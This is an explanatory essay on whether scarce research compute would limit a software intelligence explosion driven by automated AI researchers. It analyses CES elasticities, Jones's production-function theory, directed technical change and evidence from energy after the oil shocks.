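# Short-run and long-run substitution when AI research is reorganized around scarce compute

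## What does it mean for AI research to be held up by compute?

AI research has two main inputs, cognitive labor and research compute. Cognitive labor is the thinking and coding behind a new method, whether people or AI systems do it. Research compute is the computation that laboratories use for experiments. It excludes the final training runs for released models and the computation needed to run AI systems as researchers. Compute holds research up when extra cognitive labor no longer adds much progress, because the machines are fully in use and new ideas must wait to be tested.

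How tightly compute limits AI research matters most for a software intelligence explosion, the scenario that *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines. In this scenario, AI systems improve AI software, the better software does better research, and progress accelerates although the stock of hardware stays the same. "Software" here covers nearly everything except the chips, including model architectures, training algorithms, data, and the scaffolding that turns a model into an agent. Skeptics argue that the AI systems would run out of compute for experiments long before they ran out of ideas to test.

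### The two inputs inside a laboratory

AI laboratories spend most of their R&D compute budgets on work other than the final training runs of the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, 9.6% of it on final training runs. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, tests of ideas before a large run, and models that were never released. These estimates cover only three companies, have wide error bars, and measure dollars rather than calculations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of calculations is probably somewhat lower than their share of spending.

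To test whether a change to the training algorithm helps, a researcher typically trains one small model with the change and another without it, compares the two, and repeats the comparison with larger models if the result looks good. Each repetition uses more compute than the last. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI ended 2025 with the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 processors. Roughly half of the company's compute that year went to serving users, which left less for experiments.

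Every step of AI research requires cognitive labor, from picking the question and designing the comparison to writing and debugging the code and interpreting the result. Until recently, people did all of this work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists three inputs to algorithmic progress: human researchers, experimental compute, and the inference compute on which AI researchers run. It quotes OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. (OpenAI evidently uses "research compute" in a wider sense than the one above.) The starting share is unknown, and Cunningham and colleagues think that spending on such inference is still low relative to spending on people and experiments.

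If AI systems took over all of this labor, its quantity would jump. Training a frontier model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so the chips used for training can afterwards run a great many copies. Eth and Davidson estimate the number at probably hundreds of thousands for a frontier system of 2025, rising to many millions within a few years. They caution that the first systems able to do the whole job might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, in which case ten million copies would be equivalent to only a few thousand people. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes in its simulations that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, each as capable as the person and thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplies cognitive labor by 900 without adding any compute for experiments.

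### The CES function and the ceiling

How much faster would research go with 900 times the labor and the same machines? Economists approach questions of this kind with the CES production function, a formula for output Y from two inputs:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is research compute instead of the usual capital, L is cognitive labor, and Y is the pace of software progress instead of the output of a factory or a country. All three are set to 1 at today's levels. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labor at those levels.

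The substitution parameter ρ governs how well one input can stand in for the other. It is easier to grasp through the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. A cost-conscious laboratory will then shift toward compute, and σ is the percentage by which its ratio of compute to labor rises. To connect the two parameters, note that such a laboratory uses each input up to the point where the ratio of their marginal products equals the ratio of their prices. For the formula above, this makes K/L proportional to the relative price of labor raised to the power 1/(1 − ρ), and so

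σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

σ is the same at every ratio of inputs, hence the name "constant elasticity of substitution". Economists call the inputs complements when σ is below 1 (ρ negative) and substitutes when it is above 1 (ρ positive). When σ = 1 (ρ = 0), the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^α L^(1−α).

With complements, the scarce input caps output. To see this, fix compute at K = 1, give the inputs equal weight (α = ½), and let labor grow without limit. Since ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero, and only the compute term is left inside the brackets:

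Y → (½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(1/|ρ|)

Even trillions of perfect researchers could not push the pace above that ceiling. The table gives the ceiling for several values of ρ, and the pace the same formula gives for the 900-fold increase in labor.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 900 times the labor | Ceiling on the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.7 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.8 | about 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
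| −0.15 | 0.87 | 13 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 30 | none |

Small differences in ρ greatly change the limit on research speed but have much less effect on the early gains. With 900 times the labor, a laboratory with ρ = −0.2 does research a third as fast as one with ρ = 0. With 100,000 times the labor, it does research about 20 times as fast as today, compared with 316 times as fast if ρ = 0. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough note, estimates that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. It therefore concludes that compute would probably not block the early stages of an explosion but might well stop it later.

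The assumption of equal weights is questionable. The general ceiling is α^(1/ρ), which is quite sensitive to α, although Forethought treats α as the less important parameter. If compute's weight α is two-thirds instead of one-half, the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 falls from about 6 to under 3. The CES function itself is a larger worry, because nobody has tested it on a ratio that changes several hundredfold. According to the same note, economists typically estimate ρ where the ratio of labor to capital varies about twofold.

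### The compute-bottleneck objection

*Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published by the research institute Epoch AI in 2025, bases the objection on the claim that research needs data from experiments as well as thought, and that the two are to some degree complements. It cites as evidence that, among the software fields Epoch AI had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each at around three to four times a year. It also notes that decades of labor-saving tools for researchers, from programming libraries to coding assistants, had produced no explosion of discoveries.

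Epoch AI acknowledged that it had no direct estimate of the strength of the complementarity. It borrowed one from US manufacturing, where economists had estimated σ between labor and capital at 0.7, and argued that a value this low would make a software-only explosion "fizzle out after less than an order of magnitude of improvement in efficiency". It allowed that AI research might be unusual, with σ at or above 1, but saw no reason from other industries to expect this, and so considered an explosion unlikely by default. Whitfill and Wu (2025) later estimated σ from data on four AI laboratories in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, but Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes both of them, call the results inconclusive.

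In the CES formula, σ = 0.7 gives ρ ≈ −0.43 and a ceiling of about five times today's pace. Forethought rounds ρ to −0.4 and gets six. Either pace would still be extraordinary if sustained for years, but skeptics do not expect it to last, because ideas get harder to find.

In a toy model by Eth and Davidson, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so the same chips can then run two researchers. Suppose each further doubling takes 50% more papers than the one before (2, 3, 4.5). Progress then explodes, with doublings that take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months and keep getting shorter, because the workforce doubles each time while the number of papers needed grows by only 50%. If the number of papers instead triples each time (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down.

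Suppose the laboratory in the explosive version has enough machines for only five papers' worth of experiments a month, however many researchers it runs. The first three doublings are unaffected. The fourth needs 6.75 papers and takes 1.35 months, and the next three take about 2, 3 and 4.6 months. Progress had accelerated only because the workforce grew faster than the difficulty of the work. Now extra researchers can't raise monthly output, so each doubling takes longer than the last. A cap on research output therefore makes progress slow down, even where diminishing returns alone would have been mild enough for an explosion.

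The toy model also helps clarify Epoch AI's claim of "less than an order of magnitude", whose origin Forethought says it does not know. An upper limit on the pace of progress differs from the total gain in efficiency before an explosion fizzles. In the capped example, the acceleration ends after three doublings, an eightfold gain, although efficiency keeps rising slowly afterwards.

Something similar follows from the CES formula. Let r be the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If effort consisted of labor alone, and labor grew in step with software efficiency, progress would accelerate whenever r exceeded 1, the threshold in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*. With compute as a fixed second input, a 1% rise in labor raises effort by less than 1%, so acceleration requires a higher r. At σ = 0.7 and equal weights,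 1% more labor adds 0.5% to effort at the start but only 0.27% once labor has grown tenfold, which raises the required r from 2 to 3.7. Eth and Davidson guess that r lies somewhere between 1 and 4 before any allowance for fixed compute, so after that tenfold growth only values near the top of their range would still produce acceleration. This is a reconstruction, but it makes Epoch AI's figure look reasonable if σ is 0.7.

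At σ = 1 the ceiling disappears, but an explosion still requires r to exceed 2, because with equal weights 1% more labor adds only 0.5% to effort.

### The reply from the long run

Proponents of a fast takeoff dispute the 0.7 figure. An elasticity measured over a year or two describes a firm fitting more workers into its existing way of working, which it can change given more time. Forethought notes that longer-run estimates of σ tend to be higher, and discusses a hypothesis from the economist Charles Jones that a shortage of capital limits what extra labor can achieve in the short run, but in the long run people invent production processes suited to the new balance of inputs, which brings σ close to 1. Applied to AI, this would mean that millions of automated researchers achieve disappointingly little at first, because they have inherited methods that human laboratories developed when researchers'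 time was scarcer relative to compute. They would then redesign the research, running smaller experiments, choosing them more carefully, and reasoning more before each one, until the shortage of compute mattered much less.

The reply succeeds only if a better method exists and researchers can find it quickly. For some questions there may be no such method, because certain facts about large models may be learnable only by training large models. The search for a method could also use much of the compute that researchers are trying to save. If the reorganization took decades, the skeptics would still be right about the years that matter for an explosion. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI systems might reorganize research in days or weeks, but gives no measurement to support that figure.

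## Why would substitution be easier in the long run?

The argument that substitution is easier in the long run rests on the Le Chatelier principle, an old result about maximization. It holds that demand for an input responds more to a change in its price when the buyer can adjust more things. When the price of petrol rises, drivers first make fewer trips. Later they also buy smaller cars, and consumption falls further. The name comes from a chemistry rule about how a system in equilibrium reacts to a disturbance. Samuelson (1960), in *An Extension of the Lechatelier Principle*, called the thermodynamic version "vague and often teleological" and turned it into a precise theorem. He applied it, among other things, to rationing, which makes households less responsive to prices because it limits what else they can change.

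### When the principle holds

Samuelson's result covered small price changes. Milgrom and Roberts (1996) extended it to large ones in *The LeChatelier Principle*. *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the le Chatelier principle* (Dekel, Quah and Sinander, 2022) extended it again, to firms for which adjustment is costly rather than impossible.

In a model that Dekel, Quah and Sinander take from Milgrom and Roberts, a firm can change its workforce at once but its capital only later. When wages fall, the firm hires. If more labor makes capital more productive, the firm then buys capital, which makes labor more productive, so the firm hires again. If more labor makes capital less productive, the firm then sheds capital, which also makes labor more productive, so the firm again hires more. Either way, the later change in capital reinforces the firm's first response.

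The argument fails if capital raises the productivity of labor at some prices and lowers it at others. For example, a laboratory might have a project worth 12 that it can complete with either two researchers or one researcher and a computing cluster that costs 4. At a salary of 3, the first option costs 6 and the second costs 7, so the laboratory hires two researchers. If the salary rises to 7, two researchers cost 14, which is more than the project is worth, so the laboratory stops the project and employs nobody until it can rent a cluster. It then hires one researcher, for a total cost of 11. Employment falls from two to zero in the short run and recovers to one in the long run, so the short-run response is larger.

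Such reversals seem to be exceptions. According to *The Le Chatelier Principle can be 'Expected' to Hold Globally* (1996), no version of the principle for large changes can hold in every case, but one holds on average under weak conditions. Dekel and colleagues also need to assume that a smaller adjustment never costs more than a larger one in the same direction. Without this condition, a laboratory that wants two more clusters, but for now can order only three or more at a time, may buy three and cut back later. The shape of these costs also determines how fast a firm adjusts, which Dekel and colleagues call an "important but distinct question". The principle therefore does not support any particular timetable.

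AI research with fixed hardware is somewhat different, because compute can't adjust even in the long run. The laboratory can change its method instead. Since it can always keep the old method, having a choice of methods never lowers its output when it adds labor. If the old method was the best one for the old mix of inputs, the short-run and long-run output curves touch at that mix, and the long-run curve never lies below the short-run curve. The long-run curve therefore bends no more sharply than the short-run curve where they touch. For production functions with constant returns to scale, such as CES, a gentler bend means a higher σ.

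So long-run σ cannot be lower than short-run σ at the starting point. The two can be equal if no other method is worth adopting, and the argument does not imply that long-run σ reaches 1.

### Putty and clay

Putty-clay models explain how production can be rigid in the short run even when engineers know many ways to organize it. A firm can choose the ratio of workers to equipment before it builds the equipment (the putty stage), but the ratio is fixed afterwards (the clay stage). For example, a company planning a textile mill can choose simple looms with many weavers or automatic looms with few. Once the looms are installed, each needs a set number of weavers, and adding more doesn't increase output.

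Jones (2003) discusses models of this kind in *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*. A country that uses such machines can change its overall ratio of capital to labor only slowly, as new machines replace old ones. If firms replace a tenth of their machines each year, 41% of the stock has the new proportions after five years and 65% after ten.

Research chips are much easier to adapt than looms. The same processors can run one large experiment or a thousand small ones, so a laboratory need not wait for its hardware to wear out. The training code, test suites and working habits are harder to change because people built them for the present mix of researchers and machines. Code is still easier to replace than a mill, which seems to favor the case for a fast takeoff, but the laboratory must find its new proportions with the chips it has, while a mill owner can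 order a different kind of loom. Putty-clay models also take the original menu of designs as given, and that menu determines σ in the long run.

### A menu of research techniques

Suppose a laboratory can choose among techniques that differ in a single number, s. Technique s gets s results from each unit of research compute K, but every result takes s units of cognitive labor L. Output is whichever is smaller, the number of results that the compute allows or the number that the labor allows:

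Y = min(sK, L/s)

Each technique on its own has σ = 0, because extra labor is useless without extra compute. With s stuck at 1, K = 1 and L = 10, output is 1 and nine-tenths of the labor is idle. If the laboratory can choose s, it maximizes output by raising s until neither input is idle. This happens when sK = L/s, so s = √(L/K) and output is √(KL), or about 3.2 in this example. This is a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, so being able to switch between rigid techniques gives a long-run σ of 1.

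If no technique can get more than s_max results from a unit of compute, output can't exceed s_max × K, and compute becomes a bottleneck again. The table compares the cases, with compute held at 1.

| Labor | s stuck at 1 | s free | s no higher than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 900 | 1 | 30 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 316 | 10 |

Up to 100 units of labor, the laboratories with and without a limit perform equally well. Someone who measured σ in that range would find it equal to 1 and could not tell that the limit existed. To make full use of the 900-fold increase in labor from Forethought's simulations, a laboratory would need s = 30, meaning that each result took a thirtieth of the compute and 30 times the labor. In machine learning, s_max depends largely on how small an experiment can be and still predict results in a frontier model.

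The example also assumes a favorable tradeoff, in which halving the compute per result only doubles the labor. Suppose it quadruples the labor instead, so that each result takes s² units of labor. The long-run function is still Cobb-Douglas, but the exponent on labor falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and 900 times the labor raises output about 10-fold instead of 30-fold. A software explosion also becomes harder, because the required r (software doublings per doubling of research effort) rises from 2 to 3.

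### Could thought replace compute entirely?

Forethought offers a thought experiment, which it tentatively credits to Ryan Greenblatt, in which s has no limit. Given infinitely many AI researchers, some could work through the arithmetic of a neural network in their heads, and so simulate an experiment on that network with cognitive labor alone. A CES function with negative ρ must therefore be wrong in the absolute limit, because it implies a ceiling that unlimited cognitive labor could exceed. Forethought grants that such a simulation is not feasible in practice.

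Workers could not feasibly replace chips by doing an experiment's arithmetic themselves. An experiment of 10^20 arithmetic operations takes a single H100 processor about three days. A billion workers doing one operation per second each would need roughly 3,200 years. AI workers would not solve the problem, because they also run on chips. If a model performs 200 billion operations to write one token (a word or part of a word), then writing out the answer to a single multiplication takes at least 200 billion operations. Simulating experiments this way would use far more compute than it saved.

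We can also learn almost nothing from the limiting case about the quantities of labor that a laboratory might actually have. The CES function with ρ = −0.4 has a ceiling of about six times today's pace. If we add one trillionth of the labor input to its output, the ceiling disappears, because the extra term grows without limit as labor increases. Yet at 100,000 times today's labor, that term adds only one ten-millionth of today's pace, so the two functions are the same for every practical purpose, even though the thought experiment rules out only the original.

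Forethought also concludes from this thought experiment and Jones's theory that values of ρ very close to zero deserve as much weight as the economists' estimates. Any case for ρ near zero has to rest on Jones's theory, because the thought experiment only rules out a strict ceiling, and a function without a ceiling can still have a σ of 0.7 over the whole feasible range.

### Jones's account

Jones wanted a long-run elasticity of exactly 1 to solve a puzzle about economic growth. US income per person had grown for 125 years with no trend in its growth rate, while equipment such as computers and machine tools kept getting cheaper relative to other goods. In a standard growth model, those facts are consistent only if the production function is Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1). But a Cobb-Douglas function keeps capital's share of income constant, and in US agriculture that share had risen from about 25%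 in 1960 to over 41% in 1996. Most estimates of σ were also below 1, though Jones considered them inconclusive.

His solution was a production function with a low σ in the short run and a σ of 1 in the long run:

Y = [α(K/K\*)^ρ + (1 − α)(L/L\*)^ρ]^(1/ρ) × (K\*)^α (A\*L\*)^(1−α)

K\* and L\* are the amounts of capital and labor that suit the current technique, A\* is its productivity, and ρ is negative. While the technique stays the same, only the bracketed term changes, so output follows a CES curve. When the inputs match the technique, the bracketed term equals 1, which leaves a Cobb-Douglas function. For example, let research compute take the place of capital, with ρ = −0.4 and equal weights on the two inputs. With compute fixed, multiplying labor by 900 then multiplies output by 4.8 under the old technique and by 30 under a technique suited to the new mix.

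Jones admitted that choosing a long-run σ of exactly 1 was "somewhat arbitrary" without a further reason. He looked for one in how people discover techniques, and the published version, *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change* (Jones, 2005), centers on this idea. It treats the familiar production function as a summary of many techniques, each of which works well at only one mix of inputs.

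Suppose technique i produces min(b_i K, a_i L) from K units of capital (here, compute) and L units of labor, so that a_i is its output per unit of labor and b_i its output per unit of capital. Research consists of drawing pairs (a_i, b_i) at random. Jones assumes that a and b are independent and that each follows a Pareto distribution. In suitable units, the chance that a exceeds x is x^(−p), and the chance that b exceeds y is y^(−q).

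The long-run function then follows from a rough count. Out of N techniques, about N·x^(−p)·y^(−q) beat both x and y. The best ones lie roughly where this count has dropped to one, which means x^p·y^q = N. To produce Y from K and L with nothing idle, a laboratory needs a technique with a = Y/L and b = Y/K. Putting these into the condition gives

Y = N^(1/(p+q)) × K^(q/(p+q)) × L^(p/(p+q))

The exponents on K and L sum to 1, so this is a Cobb-Douglas function, with the number of techniques as the productivity term. Jones proves the result rigorously as N grows large, using extreme value theory. He also ran a simulation that drew 300 techniques with p = 4 and q = 2, and it gave an exponent on capital of 0.336, compared with the formula's prediction of one-third.

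In a longer simulation, individual techniques allowed a little substitution (σ = 0.5), and the number of known techniques grew by about 10% per period, reaching nearly a million after 100 periods. The simulated economy typically used one technique for a while, moving along its CES curve with diminishing returns, and then switched to a better one.

### Do research methods fit the model?

Forethought applies Jones's theory to AI research by noting that there are many methods for improving AI. Besides running smaller and better experiments, laboratories could improve the scaffolding around a model or have AI systems generate training data for their successors. Each method has its own ρ, and laboratories would use whichever was most favorable. This is the same envelope argument, and it is a good reason to expect long-run σ to exceed short-run σ. But it implies a long-run σ of 1 only if research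 methods resemble Jones's random draws.

A Pareto distribution has no typical scale, which Jones illustrates by contrasting incomes with heights. When a new income beats the highest in a sample, the chance that it does so by at least 5% is about the same whether the old record was $240,000 or any other amount. With heights, this chance shrinks as the record rises, because human height is limited. Savings of compute would have to behave like incomes, so that even after researchers had cut the compute per experiment a thousandfold, the next improvement would be as large in percentage terms as the first. If instead an experiment needs some minimum size to reveal anything about a frontier model, savings behave like heights, and the limit s_max applies again.

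The main evidence for Pareto distributions is indirect. Jones cites a result by the economist Samuel Kortum, who showed that models of growth through random search produce steady growth only if the distribution of ideas has a Pareto tail. With thinner tails, growth fades. This is a fair argument about the whole economy over a century, but very weak evidence about methods for one kind of experiment. The economy has also moved toward more capital per worker, whereas a laboratory full of automated researchers would need techniques that work with far less compute per researcher. The history of growth includes few tests of such techniques.

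The assumption that a technique's two productivities are independent is even more fragile. Growiec (2006) let them depend on each other and obtained a family of long-run production functions that includes both CES and Cobb-Douglas. *A new class of production functions and an argument against purely labor-augmenting technical change* finds that even very slight changes to Jones's assumptions overturn his result.

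Growiec describes the dependence between a and b with a standard formula called the Clayton copula. If we use the form in which very high values of a and b tend to occur together, set p = q = 2, and repeat the count, a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of only 0.09 is enough to give ρ = −0.4 in the long run, which is about the manufacturing figure that skeptics use. If the techniques that save the most compute also tend to save the most labor, the same few techniques are best at every mix of compute and labor, and a laboratory with many new researchers has little to switch to. Some research methods surely save both. A more reliable benchmark, for instance, reduces reruns and saves researchers' time.

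Even if both assumptions hold, a laboratory needs enough techniques to choose from. In Jones's model, when capital per worker is low, the share of techniques that can employ every worker is proportional to capital per worker raised to the power q. With q = 2, the value in his first simulation, a 900-fold drop in compute per researcher makes suitable techniques 810,000 times rarer. If the laboratory knows no suitable technique, some of its researchers sit idle and compute limits output as before.

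The 810,000 figure may be much too pessimistic, because the researchers in Jones's model draw techniques without regard to which input is scarce. A laboratory short of compute would presumably look for methods that save compute.

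## Does scarcity steer invention toward saving the scarce input?

Economists call it induced innovation, or directed technical change, when the scarcity of an input changes what inventors work on. John Hicks, a British economist, proposed in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when an input becomes expensive relative to others, inventors look for ways to use less of it.

### Salter's objection

In *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960), the Australian economist W. E. G. Salter pointed out that expensive labor gives firms no reason to look for labor-saving inventions in particular, unless those are easier to find. Firms want to reduce their total cost, whichever input the saving comes from. Even after wages rise, an invention that saves $100 of labor is worth exactly as much as one that saves $100 of machinery.

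The usual answer, which Charles Kennedy and others developed in the 1960s, is that inventors mostly choose between lines of work that each offer a percentage saving on some input, rather than between savings of equal dollar value. The same percentage saving is worth more on an input that makes up more of the cost. If a laboratory spends 90% of its budget on compute and 10% on labor, halving the compute per experiment saves 45% of the budget, while halving the labor saves 5%.

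On this account, scarcity steers invention toward saving the scarce input only if it raises that input's share of total cost, which depends on σ. When σ is below 1, a 10% rise in the relative price of compute lowers the ratio of compute to labor by less than 10%, so compute's share of cost rises. When σ is above 1, firms switch away from compute so readily that its share falls, and inventors have more reason to look for ways to save labor. In a CES function with σ = 0.7 and equal weights, with each input valued at its marginal product, increasing labor to 900 times today's level while holding compute fixed raises compute's share from 50% to 95%. A 1% saving on compute is then worth about 18 times as much as a 1% saving on labor.

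### Acemoglu's two effects

Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, derived the direction of invention from the profits inventors can expect. His MIT lecture slides, *14.452 Economic Growth* (Acemoglu 2024), present the model step by step. Each of two inputs works with its own kind of tools to make an intermediate good, and the two goods combine into final output. For a laboratory, the inputs could be research compute K and cognitive labor L. Software that packs more experiments onto each chip is a tool for compute, and a debugging assistant is a tool for labor. N_K and N_L are the numbers of compute tools and labor tools, and a higher N_K means that each unit of compute achieves more. Economists call an invention that raises N_K "compute-augmenting". It saves compute in the sense that the laboratory gets the same results from less of it.

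In the model, the value V of a new tool depends on the price p of the good it helps to make and on how much of its input there is to use it:

V_K/V_L = (p_K/p_L)^(1/β) × K/L

β is a constant between 0 and 1. The term K/L is the market-size effect: an abundant input offers more customers for its tools. The price term works in the opposite direction, because goods made with a scarce input are expensive, and a tool for making an expensive good is worth more.

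Prices themselves depend on the inputs and the tools. Once Acemoglu solves for them, the relative value of the two kinds of invention becomes

V_K/V_L ∝ (N_K/N_L)^(−1/σ) × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

When σ is below 1, the exponent on K/L is negative, so a shortage of compute makes compute-saving inventions more valuable. For example, if labor grows tenfold at σ = 0.7, the market-size effect alone would make tools for labor ten times as valuable relative to tools for compute. But the price effect divides that relative value by 27, so tools for compute become 2.7 times as valuable relative to tools for labor. At σ = 1 the two effects cancel, and above 1 the market-size effect is larger.

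Acemoglu also proves that induced inventions always raise the relative demand for the input that has become abundant. This is consistent with inventions saving the scarce input, because when σ is below 1, saving the scarce input raises relative demand for the abundant one. If an invention halves the compute each experiment needs, a laboratory with idle researchers can run twice as many experiments and has more use for their time.

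### How far the elasticity rises

In the basic version of the model, a new tool costs a fixed amount of resources, whichever kind it is. Inventors keep shifting toward the more profitable kind until V_K/V_L equals the ratio of these costs, which is a constant. Solving the last equation for the mix of tools gives

N_K/N_L ∝ (K/L)^(σ−1)

With σ = 0.7, a tenfold rise in labor eventually doubles the compute-saving technology relative to the labor-saving kind. To find the long-run elasticity, we need the relative price of the two inputs. While the tools stay the same, it is

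w_K/w_L ∝ (N_K/N_L)^((σ−1)/σ) × (K/L)^(−1/σ)

Substituting the long-run mix of tools turns the exponent on K/L into (σ−1)²/σ − 1/σ, which simplifies to σ − 2. The elasticity of substitution is the inverse of this exponent with the sign reversed:

long-run σ = 1/(2 − σ)

Directed invention therefore raises the manufacturing elasticity only from 0.7 to 0.77 in the long run. It would raise an elasticity of zero only to 0.5, so neither long-run value is near 1.

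The gain is small because new tools cost the same however many already exist. The tenth tool adds 11% to a stock of nine, while the hundredth adds 1% to a stock of 99, so a laboratory that concentrates on saving compute gets smaller and smaller percentage gains. But research often builds on itself, and someone who has already made experiments ten times cheaper may know better how to make them cheaper still. Acemoglu adds this with a parameter δ. At δ = 0, progress on either kind of tool makes further work on both equally productive. At δ = 1, each line of research benefits only from its own past, and a given effort always adds the same percentage to its stock. Repeating the derivation gives

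long-run σ = (1 − δσ)/(2 − δ − σ)

| δ | Long-run value if short-run σ = 0.7 | Long-run value if short-run σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At δ = 1, a given research effort always produces the same percentage saving, so its value is proportional to the input's share of total cost, as in the answer to Salter. When labor increases and compute's share rises, research shifts to compute-saving tools until that share has come back down. Cost shares therefore return to the same level at every ratio of inputs, which is characteristic of a Cobb-Douglas function, so long-run σ is 1. A tenfold rise in labor eventually leads to a tenfold rise in N_K/N_L, which restores the original ratio of effective compute to effective labor.

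Acemoglu says that δ is hard to measure. A value of 1 is the extreme case, and it requires much the same assumption as Jones's Pareto distribution, which is that the next 10% saving is no harder to find than the last, however many have already been found. In the table, most of the increase in σ comes when δ is above one-half, so a moderate dependence on past research does little to support the fast-takeoff argument.

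### A ceiling that moves

So far the comparison has been between different mixes of tools, with the total amount of invention held fixed. A long-run σ below 1 means that output still has a ceiling under that condition. To see how high it is, let B be the laboratory's total stock of inventions relative to today's, so that N_K + N_L = 2B. If the laboratory always picks the best mix, the basic model with equal weights implies

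Y = B × [½K^(σ−1) + ½L^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1))

This is a CES function with an elasticity of 1/(2 − σ), multiplied by B. With σ = 0.7, K = 1 and B = 1, the ceiling is about ten times today's pace, compared with five when the tools can't change. It doubles because a laboratory with unlimited labor has no use for labor-saving tools, so it puts all of its inventive effort into saving compute instead of half. With 900 times the labor, the pace is 6.7 times today's, compared with 4.5 when the tools can't change.

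But B, the stock of inventions, rises above 1 if inventors keep working. The ceiling then rises in proportion to B, even though the elasticity σ remains 0.77. Skeptics who infer from σ < 1 that progress must stop are assuming that B stops growing or grows too slowly to matter.

In the capped version of Eth and Davidson's toy model, each doubling of software efficiency takes 50% more papers than the last, but the number of papers produced per month is fixed, so each doubling takes longer. If every doubling also cut the compute needed per paper by a third, the cap would rise by 50% each time and the doublings would all take the same time. Larger savings would make each doubling shorter than the last. Takeoff then depends on whether research methods improve faster than research gets harder, which can't be determined from the elasticity of substitution alone.

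### Energy after the oil shocks

Fossil fuel is the best-studied case of an input that was nearly impossible to replace in the short run. In *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021) applied a model of directed invention to the United States. In the 2019 version, they treat capital and labor as one combined input and fossil energy as the other. Energy's share of output closely followed the fuel price through the oil shocks, which can happen only if firms barely cut their fuel use when the price jumps. The estimates of annual σ are therefore tiny, about 0.05 with one statistical method and 0.005 with another.

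Given such a low σ, they could infer the level of energy-saving technology from output, fuel use and prices. That level grew by 0.1% a year between 1949 and 1973, then by 2.54% a year after the first oil shock, multiplying it by about 2.5 by 2009. Growth in technology that augmented capital and labor slowed at around the same time, as one would expect if the two kinds of research compete for the same scientists and engineers. The long-run point estimates imply that giving up 0.1 percentage points of annual growth in capital-labor technology adds about 1.4 points to annual growth in energy-saving technology. Comparing only the main historical periods gives a less favorable tradeoff.

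Fuel-saving technology hardly improved before 1973 because firms had little reason to work on it. Someone extrapolating from those years would have wrongly concluded that it would keep improving slowly even once firms had a reason. This is encouraging for proponents of a fast takeoff, some of whom argue that laboratories designed their algorithms for a world in which compute kept growing. If they are right, compute-saving methods may also have improved slowly because laboratories had little reason to work on them.

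However, measured energy-saving technology can rise without any invention. When σ is close to zero, its formula reduces almost exactly to output per unit of fossil fuel. That ratio rises when an economy moves from steelmaking to banking. It also rises when a country switches from coal to nuclear power, because the energy data cover only fossil fuels. Hassler and colleagues checked manufacturing separately and found a similar but less pronounced break around 1973.

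The long-run elasticity near 1 also follows largely from the model's assumption that effort raises each technology by a percentage of its own past level, which corresponds to δ = 1 in Acemoglu's version. The elasticity is exactly 1 only in a special case, where growth in one technology trades off against growth in the other at a constant proportional rate. The estimated tradeoff is more general but keeps the same assumption. *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) uses the same mechanism in a global model and again finds much higher substitutability in the long run, with fairly stable cost shares.

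Their projection illustrates how the limit that scarce fuel places on output can rise over time. In the long run of the estimated model, fossil fuel use falls by 1.5% a year while consumption grows by 1.94%, because energy-saving technology improves by about 3.5% a year. Output can hardly exceed what the available fuel allows at any moment, but it keeps growing as the fuel runs down. Energy's share of income settles at about 7%, whereas it would approach 100% without directed invention.

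### Patents, appliances and crops

Patent counts measure invention more directly than output per barrel. In a 2002 paper, David Popp studied US energy patents from 1970 to 1994 and, as Hassler and colleagues report, estimated a long-run elasticity of 0.35, meaning that 10% higher energy prices lead to about 3.5% more energy patents. Ley, Stucki and Woerter found a similar response in 18 OECD countries over 30 years. Industries produced 3.4% more green innovations when energy prices had averaged 10% higher over the previous five years, and the effect grew with longer lags. Both estimates measure how much inventors respond to prices. They aren't values of σ, because patent counts don't measure how much energy the inventions save. Hassler and colleagues think such microeconomic studies suggest somewhat less flexibility than their own aggregate estimates.

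Popp also found that the quality of existing knowledge strongly affected patenting. High prices produce more inventions when recent scientific work has given inventors something to build on.

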